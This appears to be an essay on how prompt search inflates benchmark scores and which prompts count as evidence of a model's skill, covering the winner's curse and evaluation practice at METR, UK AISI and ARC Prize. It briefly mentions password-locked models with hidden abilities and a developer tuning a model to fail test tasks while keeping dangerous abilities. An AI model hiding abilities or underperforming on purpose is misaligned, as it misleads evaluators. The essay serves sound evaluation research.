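Suppose someone fixes N prompts before seeing any scores and then picks the one that scores best. The choice has N possible outcomes, so it can carry at most log₂ N bits of information about the test answers, however long the prompts are. That is 5.6 bits for 50 prompts and 10 bits for 1,024. Picking the best prompt inflates its score by at most √(2 ln N) standard errors on average. This limit equals 1.18 times the square root of the number of bits, so it doubles when the number of bits quadruples.

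Choosing the best of 1,024 prompts supplies at most ten bits of information about the answers, far less than the 200 bits in an answer key to 100 four-choice questions. Ten bits can still raise a score, though. A random answer sheet gets 25 of these questions right on average, and the best of 1,024 random sheets gets about 39.

A searcher who sees the score after every trial can learn much more of the answer key than one who fixes all the prompts in advance. Suppose the prompt can contain an answer sheet for a test of 100 four-choice questions, and the searcher sees only the total score. The searcher first tries a sheet with A for every question, then changes the answer to question 1 to B. If the score rises, the right answer is B, and if it falls, the right answer is A. If it stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more trial settles it. Repeating this for every question recovers the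 key in at most 201 trials, whereas the best of 201 random sheets fixed in advance would get only about 37 answers right.

Each score on 100 questions has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, and an optimiser can use all the scores so far to choose the next prompt. In principle, 30 trials could provide the full 200 bits. An optimiser that also reads the failed questions and their correct answers gets far more information from each trial.

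Real prompt searches are less systematic, but they still leak information about the selection questions into the prompt. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The loop kept a rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. With 16 selection questions, final accuracy was 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

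Hu and Tang found the same problem in the validation scores of the prompt optimiser GEPA. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, a version of GEPA with 16 validation questions had a reported gain of 18.8 points, of which only 1.2 were real. With 256 validation questions, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The problem doesn't affect GEPA's published results, which come from separate test questions.

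Some accepted prompts add more inflation than others. A prompt that wins partly by luck has an inflated score, and later prompts must beat that score to replace it. With 16 questions, rewrites that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points predicted for a fresh set of questions.

### Choosing a prompt without extra labels

Researchers often describe a prompt with five solved examples as needing only five labelled examples, even if they used hundreds more to choose its wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested how much choosing the wording still helps when researchers can use only the examples in the prompt to choose it. They call this setting true few-shot learning.

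They used LAMA, the test of factual knowledge that Zhong and colleagues also used, without the facts that are easy to guess. They tested an average of 12 candidate prompts for each type of fact, on nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters. One way they compared the prompts was to leave out each of the five examples in turn and measure how well the model predicted it from the other four.

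The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompts. Their gain over an average prompt was only 20 to 40% of the best prompt's gain. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve the results.

Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work greatly overestimated how well models learn from a few examples. The 5 to 7 points may be partly inflated, because the best prompt seems to have been chosen and scored on the same test questions.

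The result matters less for the question of latent skill. Choosing one of at most 16 prompts conveys at most four bits of information from the labels for each type of fact, so if the best prompt also does better on new facts, the extra labels have mainly helped to find a good wording. They do undermine a claim that the method needs hardly any data. Perez and colleagues also mention the image classifier CLIP, whose accuracy without solved examples had benefited from prompts tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

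### Changes of format

Sclar and colleagues measured how much scores depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether a field name is in capitals, what punctuation follows it, and whether the answer options have letters or numbers. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, keeping the wording and the solved examples the same. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest difference, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

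The gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the difference between formats, because good luck tends to raise the best score and bad luck tends to lower the worst. If ten equally good formats had a true accuracy of 60% and independent errors on 1,000 questions, the gap would be about 4.8 points. The median gap of 7.5 may therefore include a fair amount of noise, though testing every format on the same questions reduces it. The gap also grows with the number of formats tried, as *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) notes about its own five wordings, so studies that tried different numbers of formats are hard to compare.

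But noise can't explain everything Sclar and colleagues found. They compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B in different prompt formats. When one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A separator or a capital letter contains no answers, so if a model reliably does better in one format, its score in the worse format understates its skill.

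Sometimes scores differ between prompts because of how the answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.5 points when another language model judged whether its written replies were right. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering, while the scoring software read only the first character of each reply. Measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. When they made each model finish its existing reasoning with a single letter, the models regained all the lost accuracy on average.

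When answers are scored soundly, newer models' average scores seem to vary less with wording and format than LLaMA-2's. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini on ARC-Challenge. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measures how many instructions a model follows. In its tests, plain text, prose and tables gave results within about 2.5 points of one another for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku and two Qwen models.

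There are exceptions. In the same study, Gemini Flash lost 18 points when 40 instructions were written as prose. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that paraphrasing mathematics questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.0% to 89.7%, although a careless paraphrase can make a question harder. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), based on 140,000 replies from four models, found sharp differences between models, largely due to whether software could extract the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten small models, with up to eight billion parameters, and found no reliable link between size and sensitivity.

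An average score can stay stable while individual answers change. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) asked GPT-4o each of its difficult science questions 100 times per prompt. Polite and commanding prompts gave significantly different results on many individual questions, but these differences disappeared in the average. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a single template is rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of each example's variability.

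Picking the best prompt separately for each question is risky. If five prompts each give the right answer 60% of the time, independently, at least one of them is right 99% of the time. Choosing one of the five for a whole test carries at most 2.3 bits of information, but choosing one for each of 100 questions can carry 232 bits, more than the 200 bits in the full answer key to 100 four-choice questions.

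### When the best prompt really is better

So far, the worked examples have assumed that all prompts are equally good. If they aren't, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard error of e. Then the expected real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is

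s² / (s² + e²)

Hu and Tang use a version of this formula, which animal breeders have also long used. Take 50 prompts with an average accuracy of 60% and let s be 4.9 points. With 100 questions each, e is also about 4.9 points, so half the lead is real. The best score will be about 76%, and that prompt's true accuracy will be about 68%. With 1,000 questions each, about 91% of the lead is real, so the best score will be about 72% and that prompt's true accuracy 70 or 71%. A best score of just over 70% can therefore come from a prompt that is truly ten points better than average, or from testing 50 equally good prompts on too few questions.

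Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of case on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They tuned prompts for 11 models and compared the best prompt's score with a weighted average over all the prompts on the shortlist. The weights were nearly equal (two prompts scoring 20% and 40% would get weights of 45% and 55%), so the difference is roughly the best prompt's lead over an average one. For mathematics prompts from a random search, the lead was 3.1 points, and it fell to 2.3 when they chose the prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. For law prompts from the optimiser DSPy, the lead fell from 1.0 points to 0.1 under the same split.

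The winning prompt's score on fresh questions is a fair estimate of what the model can do with that prompt. It is also a better guide to latent skill than the average over all prompts, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the method or the answers. The average measures how well the model does when nobody has looked for a good prompt. Similarly, *State of What Art?* (2024), which called for tests to use many prompts, recommends the average over a large collection of prompts for measuring robustness, and each model's best prompt for choosing a model to build a particular product.

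### Remedies and their costs

Reporting the number of prompts tried takes almost no effort and lets readers estimate how much the best score may be inflated. A complete count is hard to give, because people forget informal trials and borrow prompts that others have already tuned on the same test. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered, count all the examples that influenced any decision, and avoid settings tuned on the same benchmark in earlier work. When a search uses feedback, each new prompt can depend on all the earlier scores, so the number of prompts alone is not enough to set an upper limit on the inflation.

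Reporting the distribution of scores shows whether the best prompt is typical or an outlier, but testing 100 prompts on 1,000 questions requires 100,000 answers. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) reduces this number by testing each prompt on only some of the questions. A statistical model estimates each prompt's quality and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict the missing results. The method can estimate the distribution of scores across hundreds of prompts with only as many answers as two to four single-prompt evaluations require. It is less suited to judging the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that it underestimated the best prompts when it had few answers, and that it gave the usual inflated best score when it had all of them.

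A confidence interval can be corrected for the choice of the best prompt out of many. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of prompts, so trying 50 prompts requires a 99.9% interval instead of a 95% one. For a best score of 71% on 100 questions, that interval runs from about 56% to 86%. It is valid whichever prompt scores best, but too wide to be of much use.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed a less wasteful correction for leaderboards that would work equally well for a fixed list of prompts. It repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of the test questions, ranks the candidates on that sample, and measures how much the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. Rescaling the average excess gives an estimate of the inflation. The method accounts for correlated errors because every candidate faces the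 same questions in each sample, but it requires each candidate's result on each question.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the top score among 173 models from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all the models had been equally good and made independent errors, the top score would have been inflated by about 4.9 points. The inflation was only 0.9 points, probably because most models are well behind the leaders and tend to fail the same tasks. That is still more than the median gain of 0.8 points among new records in 2025.

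Both corrections assume that the candidates were fixed before anyone saw their scores. If earlier scores guided the search for later candidates, the safest remedy is a held-out test set, though this leaves fewer questions for choosing a prompt and for scoring it. If someone with 200 questions uses half to choose a prompt and half to score it, the final score has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 were used for scoring.

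Hu and Tang tested a small version of this remedy on loops with 16 selection questions. They scored the first and last prompts on 64 fresh questions, which took 128 answers, a tenth as many as the search used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Reliably measuring gains of only a few points would take a few hundred fresh questions.

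## Proposed rules for which prompts count as evidence of skill

Scoring a prompt on fresh questions corrects for luck in choosing it, but the prompt may still have supplied the method for answering them. Researchers and evaluators have therefore suggested limits on which prompts should count as evidence of skill, either as explicit rules or as assumptions behind a measurement.

### Six limits

The simplest limit is a cap on the prompt's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use one when they define a model as (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits gets it to performance δ. The best argument for a cap is that a short prompt can't hold the answers to a long test. A cap doesn't help when the answer is short. It can also exclude a real skill, because an unusual task may take a page to describe. For example, the optimiser GEPA produced a long prompt for HotpotQA that mostly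 explained the model's job.

Another proposal is to cap the search effort or the number of prompts tried. The Codex paper set a similar limit on fine-tuning by requiring that it use far less data than the original training. When few prompts are tried, choosing among them can reveal little about the answers. But a cap doesn't stop someone who already knows the answer from writing it into the first prompt. A capped search would also almost certainly miss a hidden ability unlocked by a password of eight lower-case letters and digits, because there are 2.8 trillion such passwords.

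A cap on information compares how much information the prompt supplies with how much the answers require. Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression ratio is a version of this for memorised text. The cap works well on a large test, such as the grade-school word problems, where a short prompt could not have contained the additional right answers, but it works badly on a single problem. The password carries about 41 bits and a six-digit product about 20, so the password would exceed the cap even though it contains nothing about multiplication. Over 1,000 products, the answers take 20,000 bits, and both the password and a short description of the method pass easily.

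Success on held-out problems is the usual standard in machine learning. ARC Prize justifies its hidden test tasks by arguing that unseen tasks require general reasoning rather than memory of particular examples. This standard rules out prompts that only supply answers to earlier problems, but not prompts that teach a method. It also can't be applied to a unique achievement, such as proving the cycle double cover conjecture.

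For open problems, the rule can instead be that the prompt's writer must not know the answer, as with the fixed prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. But a writer may still know a promising strategy, like the user who suggested spherical harmonics to ChatGPT, and one who sees the score after each attempt can gradually work out the answers. Taken literally, the rule is also too strict, because it would reject "What is 347 × 628?" from anyone who had used a calculator first. A better test is whether someone who didn't know the answer could have written the same prompt.

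The last proposal is to count only prompts that an ordinary user might write. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, discuss a related view behind HELM, a large collection of tests from 2022. HELM's developers treated prompts as part of users' behaviour and gave every model the same ones. Testing with ordinary prompts shows what people are likely to get from a model, but it misses skills that only an expert's prompt brings out. The rule can also admit prompts that contain the answer, because users often include a guess in their question, and a model that always agrees will be right whenever the user is. What counts as an ordinary prompt also changes over time, since anyone can copy a good prompt once someone has published it.

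The table applies these limits to five prompts for three-digit multiplication. The repeated answer and the gibberish are for 347 × 628 only. The search for the gibberish tested thousands of candidates against the answer. For the other three prompts, we assume that the model correctly answers 1,000 new multiplication problems. The explanation has about 500 tokens and the worked examples have about 100,000. For the information cap, we count each prompt token as 16 bits and each product as 20 bits.

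| Limit | "Repeat 217,916" | Optimised gibberish, ten tokens | "Let's think step by step" | Explanation of long multiplication | 1,000 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 tokens | Counts | Counts | Counts | Excluded | Excluded |
| At most 20 prompts tried | Counts | Excluded | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fewer bits than the answers | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
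| Works on held-out problems | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writer doesn't know the answers | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An ordinary user might write it | Excluded | Excluded | Counts | Doubtful | Excluded |

Every proposed limit accepts the request to work in steps. The limits differ on the explanation and the worked examples, because either could have taught the model to multiply or only reminded it how. Combining the length cap with held-out problems would accept only the request for steps out of the three. But it would also accept a ten-word hint containing the key idea and reject a long prompt that only describes the task, so someone would still have to read each prompt and judge what it supplies.

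### What evaluators do now

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published elicitation guidelines that restrict what evaluators may fix after seeing the test but don't limit the prompt's length. Evaluators first improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set and sort the remaining failures.

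METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work for almost any task. Examples are refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions. Evaluators should fix such failures even during the test, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it counts as a failure if it is still there at test time. Trade-offs fall between the two, where an easy fix for one task could cause trouble on others. For instance, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens.

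The same distinction applies to information in the prompt. A failure is spurious if the model only lacked information that the same text could supply for every task, such as today's date or how its tools work. If the model lacked a hint that only a particular task requires, the failure is real. METR adds that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour. This is stricter than requiring that the prompt's writer not know the answer, because it also excludes expert knowledge of the method.

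Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator could add a general request to work in steps during the test, but not an explanation of long multiplication. The explanation would be acceptable if the evaluator had developed it on the development set, and so would training on worked examples. METR wants to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, so it has no reason to exclude all teaching.

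METR's guidelines set no maximum number of trials. Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and the five main causes of failure, even if new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, but they needn't rule out that another team might find one by trying 100 strategies. METR also lists warning signs, such as a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, or scores that vary widely between attempts at the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. It suggests, but doesn't require, trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model.

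METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that the result may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, still directs evaluators of AI agents to METR's example protocol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more concerned about searching too little. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for researchers, which includes trying every prompting technique that might improve performance, as well as setting a baseline, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage and reporting negative results. According to the institute, elicitation can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

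The summary sets no limit on prompt length, the number of trials or the information supplied. It describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing latent abilities, and its techniques include internet access and choosing the best of several replies. It therefore doesn't separate what the model could already do from what the additions contribute. UK AISI has also found that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute changes its measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

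ARC Prize sets the strictest limits of the three on what a prompt may contain. Its testing policy aims to treat people and AI systems alike, so that nobody benefits from extra "information, context, strategy, or answers". The official leaderboard excludes software built for its puzzle games in general, even if the designers never saw the test games. A held-out test alone would not exclude such software. ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, which limits how much they can learn from repeated scores.

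Outside teams can submit their own systems, but their scores on public and hidden tasks must be within 3 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The policy also caps the cost of each run on the hidden tasks used for testing commercial models at $10,000. Yet ARC Prize lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for its GPT-6 Astra runs on those tasks, so either the cap has exceptions or it was introduced after those runs.

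METR and ARC Prize both require separate test problems and restrict task-specific help, while AISI's summary mentions only data leakage. None of these documents proposes a way to measure how much information a prompt supplies.

### Success when the model tries

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin ask what it means for a model to be able to do something. They believe most AI researchers work with what they call the orthodox view, that a model has an ability if there are some conditions, including a choice of prompt, under which it succeeds reliably. As a counterexample, they give the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", to which the reply "57" is correct only by coincidence.

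The orthodox view has a problem even if success must be reliable. Harding and Sharadin define a prompting strategy as any rule that turns problems into inputs. The catalogue with a separate prompt for each product is such a rule, so a model that can only repeat numbers would count as able to multiply.

Their solution adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if trying would lead to success. A model has an ability if, under some conditions, its outputs across problems are reliably correct when they are best explained as directed at the task. For short, they say the model is "trying" when its output is best explained this way, without claiming that models have intentions.

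The evaluator tests whether an output was an attempt by changing the input. The output should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. If the model is adding, changing the problem to 24 + 34 should produce 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should make no difference. The model that was told to output 57 fails the first check because it still outputs 57. In the full procedure, the evaluator gives the model many problems under several prompts and discards the outputs that were not attempts. The model has the ability if the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one prompt.

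This helps explain why prompts work. In Harding and Sharadin's view, solved examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking for written reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes it attempt them less often, so the ability usually remains.

The instruction to repeat 217,916 fails this test, and the gibberish presumably would too. The other three prompts in the table pass. After an explanation of long multiplication, the output changes with the numbers and not with the phrasing, so the model counts as able to multiply regardless of where the method came from. The account distinguishes skill from repetition, but not latent skill from taught skill. In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin say that a man who had memorised every Ming vase could fairly be called able to detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a prompt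 containing the full table of products would make a model able to multiply three-digit numbers.

Harding and Sharadin's partial answer is to treat anything that stays the same across all tests as part of the model. A model that always came with an explanation of multiplication would then be a new system with its own abilities. But evaluators usually vary prompts, so Harding and Sharadin count prompts as conditions of the test.

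The catalogue is also harder to detect than the instruction to output 57. If the evaluator changes 347 to 348, the catalogue supplies "Repeat 218,544", and the output changes just as it would if the model were multiplying. To detect it, the evaluator has to change the number in the prompt without changing the problem. Harding and Sharadin recommend looking for changes that distinguish one explanation from another, but an evaluator must first think of the alternative explanation.

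They discuss several other difficulties, some of which came from the paper's referees:

- In translation, any change to the text may matter, which leaves no irrelevant change to test.
- It is unclear how much one must reword a question to be sure that the model hasn't memorised the answer.
- Behaviour alone can't settle which explanation of an output is best. They suggest that evaluators may also have to examine the model's internal workings.
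- A model may attempt very few of the problems. If it tries 3 out of 1,000 and gets all three right, that is weak evidence of a general ability.

Another objection involves a model trained so well to avoid hate speech that no prompt could make it try to produce any. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could add a condition from earlier work on human abilities, which requires that there be something the model is reasonably likely to do that would lead to success. Whether the model has the ability would then depend on how likely it is to do that thing, which is a matter of degree.

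### A curve instead of a yes or no

The rival view replaces the yes-or-no question with a curve that shows how well a model performs with different amounts of help. It holds that there is no further fact about what the model can do by itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't go quite so far, but they study the whole curve of performance against program length because they found no principled way to choose a single b and δ for their definition.

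Other papers also define capability relative to conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it with a limited computing budget is above a chosen threshold, and as out of reach if that chance is practically zero. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions.

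The best argument for the curve is that every test gives the model some help, because every score depends on a prompt, a decoding rule and a limit on output. OpenAI similarly says that benchmarks rarely measure models in isolation. Harding and Sharadin themselves describe the boundary between a model and its test conditions as largely a matter of convention.

But the curve still describes the model, as long as the kind of help is fixed. On grade-school word problems, for example, Olmo3-7B's curve stays close to zero with random weights but rises far above zero after pre-training. The far end of a curve is less informative. The pre-trained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, reached its best score on these problems only with a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so the program could have replaced the model entirely.

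Different kinds of help are also hard to put on one scale. For example, more computation doesn't always raise the score. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The reasoning setting made little difference in the harness that kept the model's private reasoning.

Measuring prompts in bits has a different problem. A 20-bit password that unlocks a skill and a 20-bit prompt that contains the answer to one multiplication problem would fall at the same point on the curve. Testing both prompts on held-out problems would distinguish them, so a curve that replaces the yes-or-no question still needs rules about which prompts to include.

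### Why the purpose matters

If an evaluator wants to know what a criminal could obtain from a model, it matters little whether the skill was latent or taught, provided the criminal could supply the same help. The evaluator should count a success if the prompt supplied a method from a public textbook, but not if it supplied the answer, because someone who already has the answer gains nothing from the model. AISI accordingly considers attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

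The limit on attempts should also match the attacker. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes allowing many attempts where that fits the threat, as in coding. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. This helps an attacker who can test each program by running it, but is less useful to someone who can't recognise a correct answer. For models whose weights are public, Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much the weights shorten the program needed for a harmful task. If they hardly shorten it, releasing them doesn't make the task easier.

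Judging whether a model failed because it lacked the ability requires almost the opposite rules. Evaluators can search for a prompt as long as they like if it supplies neither the method nor the answers. A password that no realistic attacker could find, because it took a trillion attempts, would still show that the model had the skill. A prompt containing a textbook method would not show this, even if an attacker could easily get it. One practical reason to search actively, according to METR, is that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of its dangerous abilities.

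Evaluators disagree about what counts as equal treatment when comparing models. HELM gave every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin object that one prompt may suit some models better than others. They would use the best prompt for each model, excluding any prompt that leads the model to repeat what it was told. ARC Prize's standard harness gives all models the same simple interface, while OpenAI recommends the settings that people use in its products. ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of set-up and labels them separately.

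Comparing one model's score in a special harness with another's in the standard harness can be very misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from a harness that preserved its reasoning, while Sol's came from the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%. If each model gets its own best prompt, a fair comparison also requires equal effort in searching for those prompts, because the best score from a larger search is more likely to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse).
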